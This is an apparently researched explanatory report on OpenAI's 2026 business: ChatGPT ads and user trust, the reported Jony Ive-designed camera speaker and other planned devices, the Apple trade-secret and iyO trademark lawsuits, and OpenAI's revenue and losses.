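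Without ads, most of these people would probably still have access to AI, but less of it. ChatGPT had a free plan without ads for more than three years, at investors' expense, and Anthropic offers a free version of Claude. OpenAI also lets free users turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and tools, which suggests what a free plan without ads might look like. But investors won't cover the cost forever, and OpenAI, which serves more than a billion people, has much higher costs than Anthropic.

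The argument that ads fund free access is a better justification for showing ads than for personalizing them. OpenAI could choose everyone's ads from the current conversation alone, as it already does for people who turn personalization off, and still earn something from free users. Personalized ads probably earn more, but OpenAI hasn't published how much, so outsiders can't judge what access users would lose if it stopped using past chats.

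Surveys of what people want seem to conflict. Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* cited research suggesting that about four in five people would accept ads in return for free AI. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% of respondents called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and only 4.2% called them acceptable. The second survey, conducted in April 2025, had just 48 participants and asked about ads within answers, while the first asked about accepting ads in exchange for free AI. The findings could both be right if people dislike ads but would rather see them than pay.

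### Did users leave?

There is no sign that users have left in large numbers. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a third between February, when the ad test began, and the fall. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few people were dismissing the ads. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". It didn't publish the numbers or explain how it measured trust.

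Worldwide growth could hide losses among the people who saw ads, because ads ran only in the United States for the first few months, while most users lived elsewhere. OpenAI also made the free plan more generous in August, which would have attracted people whatever they thought of the ads. Forrester had expected some people who avoid ads to use ChatGPT less for a while, and put the share who would move to a paid plan at 6%. The number of paying subscribers rose sharply during the year, but new features could also explain that.

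Many users may also have seen few ads. Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions* found an ad on about a fifth of questions that opened a new chat, and SE Ranking found ads on 26% of commercial prompts. The academic audit collected only about one ad per 35 conversations. People could react differently if ads become more frequent.

OpenAI could settle much of this by withholding ads from a random group of free users, changing nothing else, and comparing how often they and the users who see ads return after six months. It could also ask both groups how much they trust ChatGPT's recommendations, and count how often each group gets an answer that names an advertiser. Large online services routinely run experiments like this, so OpenAI may already have the results.

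## The devices OpenAI is building

Altman and Jony Ive, who designed the original iPhone at Apple, had worked together for about two years before they announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would buy Ive's hardware company, io. OpenAI paid about $6.5 billion, roughly half its 2025 revenue, for a company that had never released a product. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple's shares fell more than 2.5% after the announcement. OpenAI completed the purchase that July.

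### Who designs and who builds

The io team became OpenAI's hardware group, which had more than 400 employees by July 2026. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Forlini and Herrera, 2026) reported that the group still works from io's original building in San Francisco, across town from OpenAI's headquarters. Ive leads the project but is not an OpenAI employee. He runs LoveFrom, a separate design firm that supplies the designs and has 50 to 60 employees in the city.

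This arrangement has reportedly caused friction. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* summarized a February 2026 report by The Information, which said that Ive has the final say on almost every design choice, while OpenAI's engineers have to turn the designs into working products. Some OpenAI employees reportedly complained that LoveFrom was secretive and slow to revise its designs.

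The first details of the product came from a staff call in May 2025, which the *Wall Street Journal* reviewed. According to MacRumors' *Details Leak About Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Set for 2026 Release* (2025), Altman and Ive pitched a pocket-sized device with no screen that would be aware of its surroundings and serve as a "third core device" alongside a laptop and a phone.

Laurene Powell Jobs, the founder of Emerson Collective, interviewed Altman and Ive that November. Altman said the first prototypes were ready and that the device would come out in less than two years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*). He compared using today's devices to walking through Times Square, and using the new one to sitting in a cabin by a lake. Axios reported that an earlier prototype had excited the team but hadn't made Altman want to "take a bite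 out of it", Ive's test of a good design.

The calm Altman described would depend on the device using what he called "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life" to determine what to filter out and when to alert its owner. Neither man said what the device looked like.

### The speaker, as reported

OpenAI has not confirmed that its first device is a speaker. Its clearest statements about the design came in a trademark lawsuit, where its chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, told the court that the first device would be neither in-ear nor wearable, according to heise's *OpenAI's AI gadget will arrive in 2027*. That rules out the earbuds code-named "Sweetpea", still a popular rumor in January 2026, at least as the first product.

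The more detailed descriptions come from unnamed sources. Most of the coverage repeats three reports by two news organizations:

| Report | Reported design | Reported price | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, February 2026 | A smart speaker with a camera and facial recognition | $200 to $300 | On sale in February 2027 at the earliest |
| Bloomberg, July 2026 | A portable speaker with a camera, a battery, no screen and parts that move on their own | No figure | Unveiling in 2026, release in 2027 |
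| Bloomberg, August 2026 | A metal doughnut about the size of a hockey puck, with lights, cameras and moving parts | $300 to $400 | Launch in 2027 |

The reports agree that the product is a speaker with a camera and that it will not go on sale before 2027. They are also consistent with what OpenAI told the court. The August comparison to a hockey puck, which is three inches wide and one inch thick, matches the "pocket-sized" device from the 2025 staff call. In July a source told Forlini and Herrera that the design was final, which makes a completely different product unlikely. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on the July report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*.

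The price is less certain. The midpoint of the reported range rose by 40%, from $250 to $350, but the two figures came from different news organizations. OpenAI may have raised its planned price, or the sources may have known about different plans. OpenAI could also change the price before launch. Both figures are well above the price of the simplest smart speakers.

### What a camera and a live voice could add

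A typical smart speaker listens for a wake word such as "Alexa", records the request that follows, answers it and goes back to waiting. It can play music or set a timer, but it has almost no information about the room unless someone provides it. In *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光*, an analysis of OpenAI's hardware plans, 张 (2026) argued that older speakers were limited by having only "ears".

OpenAI reportedly wants its speaker to act without waiting for a request. The Information described an internal presentation in which employees heard that the speaker would observe its users and suggest ways to reach their goals. For example, it might suggest an early night before a morning meeting. The owner's email could provide the meeting time, and the camera could show that the owner was still awake. In a home with several people, facial recognition could help match the meeting to the right person.

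The camera could also help the speaker choose a good moment to speak. Without it, the speaker might interrupt a phone call or talk to an empty room. 张 suggested that a camera could keep unprompted help from becoming a nuisance, but noted that owners would have to let a machine that moves by itself keep watching their home.

Bloomberg reported that the speaker would run a more advanced version of GPT-Live, a voice mode OpenAI released in July 2026. Older voice assistants wait for the user to finish speaking, process the request, and then reply. GPT-Live can listen while it talks. If it starts reading out the wrong recipe, the user can say "no, the other one" and it can switch recipes without a new command.

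Voice and vision could be more useful together. New Atlas' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-designed AI device targets home use* described how understanding context was the hard part of building a home voice assistant. If someone says "turn that off", the assistant has to work out what "that" is. A camera could show that the person is pointing at a lamp. OpenAI hasn't demonstrated this in public, and a model that holds a good conversation could still turn off the wrong device.

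Bloomberg's sources said the moving parts should make the speaker seem alive. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), the parts would move when the speaker responds, and lights would come on when it is listening. The movement and lights would also be useful because the speaker has no screen to show that it has heard a request.

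Some products already do part of this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, wrote that Amazon and Google have added AI models to their speakers, and that in June Google released a speaker built for its Gemini models. Reviewers liked its more natural conversation but found that it ignored some questions and sometimes got confused. ElliQ, a companion device for older adults that Intuition Robotics released in 2022, has moving parts and starts conversations several times a day. OpenAI's speaker would therefore be new mainly in combining these features with ChatGPT and detailed knowledge of its owner's life.

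New Atlas also noted that nobody outside the project knows how much of the processing will happen on the device. If most of it happens in data centers, the device would have to send them images from people's homes. OpenAI would also have to pay for the computing, and a speaker that monitors a room all day could need far more computing than a chatbot that runs only when someone asks a question. ChannelNews' *OpenAI Tipped To Launch AI Smart Speaker With Camera* reported that computing requirements had already slowed the project.

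The Information reported in February that people would be able to buy things through the speaker. A month later, OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout, its own system for purchases in ChatGPT, so any shopping feature on the speaker may now work differently than first reported.

### Codex Micro, the first device to ship

The first hardware OpenAI shipped was Codex Micro, a small $230 keypad for programmers. It has 13 programmable keys for controlling agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI made it with Work Louder, a specialist keyboard company, and it reached customers in July 2026, the day after Bloomberg's first report on the speaker.

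Codex Micro shows that OpenAI can bring a simple accessory to market with an experienced partner. That is weak evidence that OpenAI can succeed with the speaker, which has cameras, a battery and moving parts and has to appeal to people who may never have written code.

The keypad also makes the phrase "first device" ambiguous. In the literal sense, OpenAI had a first device on the market in the second half of 2026. But when Lehane made his promise in January, Axios was asking about the device that came out of the io purchase. In late July, after Codex Micro had shipped, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's consumer hardware that a "family of devices" was "coming soon", but gave no date, according to *Not just one* (Gangwar, 2026).

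### The phone, glasses and lamp

Brockman didn't say which devices were in the family. Bloomberg reported in July that about five were in development, with the speaker first. The evidence for the others varies:

| Device | Reported timing | How firm the report is |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Mass production in the first half of 2027 | An analyst has named suppliers, but OpenAI has not confirmed it |
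| Glasses | Mass production no earlier than 2028 | OpenAI was still considering them in February 2026 |
| Lamp | 2028 or later | A prototype, with no confirmed release date |
| Earbuds or a pendant | No date | Possible products that OpenAI may never make |

The phone reports are the most specific, and they come mainly from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows electronics suppliers. In April 2026 Kuo described a phone built around AI agents, with an interface that keeps track of what the user is doing instead of presenting separate apps. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* reported that the phone would use a custom MediaTek processor and that Luxshare, a Chinese manufacturer, would probably build it. Kuo first expected mass production in 2028 but later changed his estimate to the first half of 2027. He thought shipments could reach about 30 million across 2027 and 2028 if development stayed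 on track.

Supplier information is useful because a company has to choose chips and factories long before it sells a phone. But companies sometimes cancel products after making those choices, and a date that moved forward by at least six months can move back. Bloomberg's July report was more cautious and described a device that could replace the smartphone as a more distant goal than the speaker. According to 张, Altman wrote on the day of Kuo's first report that it was time to rethink operating systems and user interfaces, which is consistent with plans for a phone but doesn't confirm them.

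A phone would also be a change of direction. In the 2025 staff call, Altman reportedly told employees that the company was not working on a phone or glasses, and Quartz noted that Ive had been skeptical of wearable technology. Those comments may have applied only to the first product. The Information warned that all the devices except the speaker were at an early stage and that OpenAI could cancel them.

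### Has OpenAI unveiled the speaker?

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not unveiled the speaker. Lehane's promise covered the second half of the year, so the company still had until 31 December to keep it.

OpenAI's original goal, reportedly stated in the May 2025 call, was to ship the first device by the end of 2026. 9to5Mac recounted a late 2025 report that three unsolved problems had delayed the project. In January, Lehane promised only that OpenAI would unveil the device.

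Three weeks later, on 9 February 2026, OpenAI told a court that its first device would not ship to customers before the end of February 2027. It had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials, MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) reported. iyO, a startup that makes audio devices, had sued in June 2025 because "io" sounds the same as its own name. OpenAI said it had decided not to use "io" for its hardware and asked to postpone a hearing until January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026).

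OpenAI had a motive to stress how far off the launch was, because iyO would have less reason to oppose postponing the hearing if nobody could buy the product yet. But a company also has good reason to be careful about what it tells a judge, and later reports of a 2027 launch agree with the filing. The end of February is only the earliest date, so OpenAI could ship the speaker in the autumn of 2027 without contradicting the filing.

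OpenAI's promise about the name did not satisfy Judge Trina Thompson, who called the attempt to delay "a red flag" at a hearing in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026). Nine days later, Thompson granted iyO a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, also records OpenAI's plan to sell its devices through its own website. OpenAI has said it will use a different name and announce it later.

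The February filing pushed the reported 2025 goal back by at least two months, but the delay didn't break any public promise, since Altman's "less than two years" runs until November 2027. OpenAI also kept to its plan for the unveiling. 财联社's *OpenAI神秘AI硬件预定年底亮相 高管评价体验“令人无法抗拒”* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Friar told an event in California in early June that the device would be out by the end of the year. The Chinese verb can mean either "unveil" or "release", but the court filing had already ruled out a release in 2026. Friar had tried the device and said it felt natural.

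Bloomberg reported in July that OpenAI still aimed to unveil the speaker in 2026 and release it in 2027. Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets a few days earlier, and by the end of August it was seeking a court order against the use of its confidential information, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). Even if OpenAI shows the speaker before New Year, customers will have to wait at least two more months to buy one.

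## Why OpenAI wants its own hardware and what could stop it

People use ChatGPT mostly on phones and computers that run Apple's, Google's or Microsoft's software. Those companies choose the built-in assistant, set the rules for what an app can do in the background, and can take a share of subscriptions sold through their app stores. In *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive's io Products firm*, Herrera (2026) described OpenAI's hardware as part of a strategy to control its own products instead of relying on large companies like Apple.

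That is a journalist's account of the motive. In public, Altman and Ive have talked more about how calm a new kind of device could feel. But OpenAI's lawyers wrote in a November court filing that its devices threaten to "outcompete Apple on what Apple views as its own turf", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Countersues Apple For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026).

### Depending on Apple

OpenAI's partnership with Apple shows the risk of relying on another company's devices. They announced in June 2024 that Apple would build ChatGPT into the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Axios reported that in January 2026 Apple turned to Google's Gemini models to help run Siri and its other AI features. OpenAI couldn't prevent a competitor's model from taking the more important role, although Apple kept its agreement with OpenAI and ChatGPT was still part of Apple's software when the companies went to court in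 July.

The Gemini deal strengthens the case for OpenAI having its own device, but it can't be the original reason for the hardware project, because OpenAI had agreed to buy io eight months earlier.

Apple's fees are a weaker reason for OpenAI to make its own hardware. Apple's standard commission on a subscription bought inside an iPhone app is 30% in the first year and 15% after that, so OpenAI would keep $14 a month from a $20 Plus subscription at first and $17 later. But OpenAI can avoid the commission by selling subscriptions on its own website, which costs far less than developing a speaker.

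A speaker would also solve only part of the problem. Its owner would probably set it up with a phone, and it would often rely on email and calendar services run by Google, Microsoft or Apple. The phone Kuo expects would give OpenAI much more control, since OpenAI could choose the default assistant and decide what it may do in the background.

### Context that an app can't collect

Altman has said he wants a device that understands its owner's whole life. An iPhone app can't gather that much information. Apple's software suspends most apps soon after they leave the screen, generally cuts off their camera access, and shows a colored dot when an app uses the microphone. ChatGPT can describe a room while the user points the phone at it, but it can't detect that the user is still awake at midnight.

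OpenAI would set these rules on its own device. The goal comes from Altman, but it is an inference that phone restrictions pushed OpenAI toward hardware. The inference fits the reported speaker well, because a phone app can't provide continuous camera monitoring of a room.

A speaker would also miss a lot of information about its user. People carry their phones to work, and the phones have their location, messages and photos, while a speaker on a kitchen counter would mostly pick up what happens in the kitchen. Apple and Google could also give their own assistants more access to a phone than they allow ChatGPT. OpenAI's agents can already read a user's email and calendar with permission, which may be enough for many of a proactive assistant's tasks.

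### How many speakers OpenAI would need to sell

At the reported price of $300 to $400, OpenAI would need to sell 2.5 million to 3.3 million speakers to bring in $1 billion. That $1 billion would equal only 2% of its annualized revenue in October and a third of its annualized ad revenue in early December.

Manufacturing, shipping and repairs would take much of the revenue from speaker sales. If they cost 75% of a $350 price, OpenAI would keep $87.50 per speaker. At that margin, $1 billion in sales would leave $250 million, and OpenAI would have to sell about 74 million speakers to recover the $6.5 billion it paid for io.

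The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman told staff in May 2025 that OpenAI would ship 100 million devices faster than any company had shipped 100 million of something new. At $300 to $400 each, that would bring in $30 billion to $40 billion and mean selling one device for every paying ChatGPT subscriber. Apple took about two and a half years to sell 100 million iPads, and it already had shops, factories and a large customer base. OpenAI might count all its devices toward the total, but even Kuo's estimate of 30 million phones would leave another 70 million devices to ship.

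The speaker could earn OpenAI more from subscriptions than from sales of the device. In 2025 OpenAI kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models for paying users. At that rate, a year of Plus would leave about $158, almost twice the $87.50 from selling a speaker. The speaker could also discourage cancellations. Switching from ChatGPT to another chatbot takes a few minutes, but someone who has paid $350 for a speaker built around ChatGPT has a reason to stay. Altman reportedly liked the idea of mailing new computers to ChatGPT subscribers, which suggests he sees the hardware and the subscription as one product.

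But this benefit includes only subscriptions that OpenAI wouldn't otherwise have sold, and many of the first buyers will probably already be subscribers. For every 100 speakers sold, about 55 buyers would have to take Plus for an extra year for subscriptions to earn as much as the hardware. If each buyer subscribed for three extra years, 18 or 19 would be enough.

OpenAI would also have to pay for computing for as long as people used the speaker, but it would receive the $87.50 only once. Unless ads covered the difference, it would need a subscription or very cheap computing to avoid losing money on its heaviest users.

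### What Apple alleges

Apple sued OpenAI, but not Ive, in federal court in San Jose on 10 July 2026. The *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, io Products and two former Apple employees who now work at OpenAI. Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, spent 24 years at Apple and led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Chang Liu worked at Apple for eight years as an electrical engineer.

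A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Apple's lawsuit makes four claims under the federal trade-secrets law and two for breach of contract, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*.

The most specific allegations concern Liu. Apple says he kept a work laptop when he left in January 2026, discovered in February that a software fault still let him into Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. One set of files ran to more than a thousand pages. Apple quotes a message in which he called the access "so funny". It also says he coached a colleague, who later joined OpenAI, on copying files without alerting Apple's security team.

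Apple accuses Tan of using its secrets to recruit staff. According to the complaint, he used an internal code name to ask a job candidate about an unannounced product, and told candidates to bring "Actual parts" from Apple to interviews. Apple also says he and his colleagues gave new hires an internal document describing Apple's security checks on departing employees.

In its complaint, Apple accuses OpenAI itself of using confidential information to approach Apple's suppliers. Apple says one supplier used a secret metal-finishing technique for OpenAI after being misled into thinking Apple had agreed. The allegation could directly affect the speaker, since Bloomberg reported that it has a metal case, but Apple doesn't say which product the technique was for.

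### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies having or wanting Apple's secrets. In *Apple is getting this wrong*, published on 3 August 2026, the company said Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It blamed Liu's access on Apple's failure to shut former employees out of its systems, and published messages in which Apple employees kept asking Liu for technical help after he left.

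The messages make Liu's contact with Apple look less secretive, although in March one Apple employee called a group conversation with him "highly irregular" and asked to leave it. The more serious accusation is that he downloaded dozens of files, and the messages don't explain why he would have done that.

The companies also disagree about a warning Apple says it sent in February. Apple alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "never responded". OpenAI says Apple's lawyer confused two surnames and emailed the wrong person, and that Apple has since admitted this. The emails OpenAI published are less favorable to both sides than their own accounts. OpenAI's general counsel received an email about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. He replied, but to Apple's in-house lawyers, to ask whether the sender really represented them. Neither side then discussed the underlying concern.

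OpenAI also quotes Apple as saying it was "resolving any issues". In the email, that phrase describes one former employee's offer to cooperate, not an end to Apple's concerns.

Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Reuters in *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, where state law lets people leave for a competitor. But he said it would be a problem for OpenAI if those employees took confidential documents and the company is using them. Both companies say OpenAI employs about 400 former Apple employees. The case depends on what some of them took and whether OpenAI used it.

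### What the court has ordered

Apple asked for a preliminary injunction on 3 August. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*, Apple had first offered to hold off if OpenAI stopped using its information, preserved evidence and allowed inspections, among other conditions. OpenAI called the motion unnecessary and asked the court to dismiss the whole case. At the end of August, Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence.

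In his first important ruling, on 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some records quickly and allowed Apple to question three individuals and a representative of OpenAI and io, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). He denied some of Apple's other requests. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reported that he called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken".

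At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But he called Apple's proposal to inspect every device containing its secrets a "huge ask". The companies reached an agreement a day later, and Davila approved it on 16 October. His order, summarized in The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026), made Apple's request for an injunction moot.

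| What Apple wants from the court | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop the defendants from using or disclosing its secrets | The defendants agreed, and the court approved the agreement |
| Make them preserve evidence | Part of the same agreement |
| Make them return Apple's property | No ruling |
| Declare that they have no right to use its confidential information | No ruling |
| Compensation, extra damages for willful theft, and legal fees | No ruling |

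The defendants also agreed to let Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts that held Apple information. Apple therefore got much of what it had asked for before filing the August motion. OpenAI avoided an injunction, which would normally have required the judge to find that Apple was likely to win. Davila has not ruled on whether anyone stole a trade secret.

In late October, the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). OpenAI withdrew its request to dismiss the case on 27 November without giving a reason.

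Apple has not asked the court to ban the speaker, so OpenAI can keep working on it. But if the evidence shows that part of the design or manufacturing process depends on Apple's secrets, OpenAI might have to change that part, and a late change to a metal case or a circuit board could delay the launch by months. The case could also settle. JURIST pointed to Apple's suit against the chip startup Rivos and Waymo's suit against Uber over self-driving technology, both of which settled after about a year or two.

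Tan faces accusations from iyO as well as Apple. In March 2026 iyO, the startup that won the injunction against the "io" name, added trade-secret claims against him and OpenAI, according to MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026).

### Suppliers and the countersuit

OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple on 27 November. They concern a former Apple employee who spent six months at OpenAI and returned to Apple in June, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*. OpenAI says this person sent dozens of documents about a prototype to personal phone numbers and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff in July. In October, OpenAI had put the number at more than a hundred files. Apple said then that it had found no evidence for the accusation, and it called the November filing an attempt to distract from Apple's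 case against OpenAI.

In its countersuit, OpenAI also says Apple encourages employees to mix work files with their personal iCloud accounts and can then accuse them of theft when they leave. If that is right, some former employees may have kept files by accident. Apple replied that its case is about deliberate theft.

The more urgent claim for the speaker is that Apple pressured suppliers it shares with OpenAI. OpenAI says Apple demanded that suppliers disclose their OpenAI projects and who was working on them. One supplier allegedly moved OpenAI's production to a night shift, and another allegedly dropped planned work because of threats from Apple. OpenAI named neither supplier, and the court hasn't tested the claims.

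Suppliers would have reason to be nervous even without a threat. Apple's complaint says OpenAI has worked with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and with Luxshare and Goertek, which also supply Apple. A supplier that earns billions of dollars from Apple would take a considerable risk if it offended Apple to work with OpenAI, whose speaker is not yet on sale.

### Humane's pin and Amazon's Echo

Several companies have already sold gadgets built around an AI assistant, and some failed badly. Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees and backed by Altman, released its AI Pin in April 2024. The pin was a $699 badge with a camera, a microphone and a small projector, and it needed a $24 monthly subscription. In August 2024, The Verge reported that Humane had shipped about 10,000 pins, against a first-year goal of 100,000, and that returns had recently outpaced sales. In February 2025,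 HP bought most of the company's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. The pins stopped working as assistants ten days later.

Reviewers complained that the pin was slow, gave wrong answers, ran hot and had poor battery life. Models are much better now, which should help with speed and accuracy. Heat and battery life matter less for a speaker that spends most of its time at home. But the pin also did very little that a phone couldn't do better, and better models haven't solved that problem, because most people who might buy OpenAI's speaker can already use ChatGPT on their phones.

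Amazon's Echo speakers, by contrast, were popular, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the company's devices business, which also includes Kindle e-readers and Fire TV, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon sold Echos cheaply, hoping owners would shop by voice, but many used them mainly to play music, set timers and check the weather, which earned Amazon little.

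A better model doesn't fix that either. It might make people use the speaker more, which would raise OpenAI's computing costs without raising its revenue. OpenAI does have some advantages over the early Echo business, since the speaker's reported price is several times that of a basic Echo and 100 million people already pay for ChatGPT. But it has less reason than Amazon did to count on shopping, because few merchants joined Instant Checkout.

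### A camera in the home

The camera in OpenAI's speaker could put people off. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and Ring paid $5.8 million to settle. The speaker would create a similar risk if it sent images to data centers and staff could look at them.

A buyer also can't consent to the camera on behalf of other people. Children, guests and cleaners may not know that the speaker's camera is on, and the reported facial recognition would make this problem harder to handle. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and Google doesn't offer familiar face detection on its Nest cameras there. OpenAI might have to leave out facial recognition in some places, which would make the speaker worse at telling household members apart.

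Stored recordings could also end up in court. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. A speaker that processed images itself and kept none would avoid much of this risk, but it would need more powerful chips, which would raise its price.

Many people already accept cameras at home. Amazon sells Echo Show displays with cameras that can recognize family members, and a cover slides over the lens. But OpenAI's speaker would reportedly watch for chances to help, so owners would have to trust it much more than an Echo Show, which mostly waits for a request.

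### Competing devices

Amazon and Google can sell an AI speaker for much less than OpenAI. Amazon includes Alexa+, its newer AI assistant, with Prime, which many American households already pay for. Google announced its speaker for Gemini at $100, a third or less of what OpenAI's will reportedly cost. Both companies can also afford to earn little on hardware because they make their money elsewhere. Reviewers found faults in Google's speaker, so OpenAI could still win on quality, but its speaker would have to be a lot better to justify an extra $200 or $300.

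Apple competes with its HomePod speakers, and by late October AppleInsider was also listing a new home product called HomeView. Apple's larger advantage is the iPhone, which already has its owner's messages, photos and location. If Gemini makes Siri good enough, iPhone owners will have less reason to buy a separate device for ChatGPT.

Meta has had more success with glasses. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, said it sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. That is over twice as many devices as OpenAI would need to sell to reach $1 billion. People also wear glasses from place to place, with a camera pointed at what is in front of them, so glasses can gather more of the context Altman wants than a speaker that stays in one room. OpenAI's own glasses reportedly won't reach mass production before 2028.

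## How ads and devices fit into OpenAI's revenue strategy

Ads and a consumer device brought in very little of OpenAI's revenue in 2026, although they dominated headlines about its plans that January. The device, a speaker, earned nothing because OpenAI had not released it, and ads supplied about 4% of annualized revenue by late November. Nearly all the rest came from subscriptions and business customers, and the company's revenue fell far short of its costs.

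### Revenue and losses in 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second and nearly three times as much as a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. This figure leaves out certain costs that the company chooses to exclude, which at technology companies often include employees' pay in shares. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion, so the adjustment probably removed about $2.6 billion of costs.

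On the adjusted figures, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar it earned, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. The loss still grew by $800 million because the company was much bigger.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below what the company had expected, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The shortfall implies that OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion, which fits an October Bloomberg report, covered by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, that the company was aiming for $70 billion by the end of the year.

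This target is easy to confuse with a $70 billion estimate of OpenAI's existing revenue. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was already close to $70 billion, then corrected the figure to $50 billion in October. The correction reflected a change in accounting method rather than a fall in sales. The higher figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales like this.

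Even the $50 billion figure is uncertain. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annualized revenue, but Landymore writes that the company combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

The *Journal* partly blamed the slowdown on a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, but that can't explain why revenue was flat in October, because OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A billing mistake described in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* can't explain October either. OpenAI had wrongly discounted subscribers' use of the new models, but it announced a fix eight days after the launch. The *Journal* also reported that customers had not increased their spending, which is a simpler explanation and covers both months.

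The slowdown did little damage to OpenAI's 2026 revenue. Second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18% from about $5.7 billion in the first quarter. If fourth-quarter revenue reaches $12.5 billion, an annualized rate of $50 billion, the year's total will be about $35 billion. That matches the full-year projection EconoTimes reported and is about 2.7 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The damage would come in 2027, because OpenAI has planned its spending around much faster growth.

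### Where the revenue comes from

At the start of 2026, consumers supplied about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and businesses about 40%. Friar expected the shares to be equal by the end of the year. On 14 August she told shareholders that business revenue had already passed consumer revenue, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese report of CNBC's coverage.

OpenAI hasn't published an exact split since then, but the growth figures allow an estimate. Mills reported that business revenue at least doubled between the end of June and the end of September, while total revenue grew by about 70%. If businesses supplied 45% to 50% of revenue at the end of June, their share would have been 53% to 59% by the end of September. The table applies that range to November's $50 billion and uses the pre-holiday pace for ad revenue.

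| Source of revenue | Estimated annualized revenue | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers, including developers | $26 billion to $29 billion | 53% to 59% |
| Consumer subscriptions and other consumer revenue | $19 billion to $22 billion | 37% to 43% |
| Ads | $2 billion | 4% |
| Speaker | None | 0% |

These estimates are rough because Mills's growth figures came with the $70 billion total, which counted more partner sales, and the mix may have changed in October and November. Payments from developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software have no separate line because the available reports don't give a figure for them. 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, treats these payments as part of the business side.

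Reports also differ on how fast consumer revenue was growing. Business revenue grew 32% in July. 凤凰网 reports that consumer revenue grew 20% that month, but 杨 gives 20% as the growth for the whole company, which would mean consumer revenue grew only 8% to 10%. Both articles cite CNBC. Either rate is fast for a single month, but the lower one would give OpenAI a stronger reason to look for new sources of consumer revenue.

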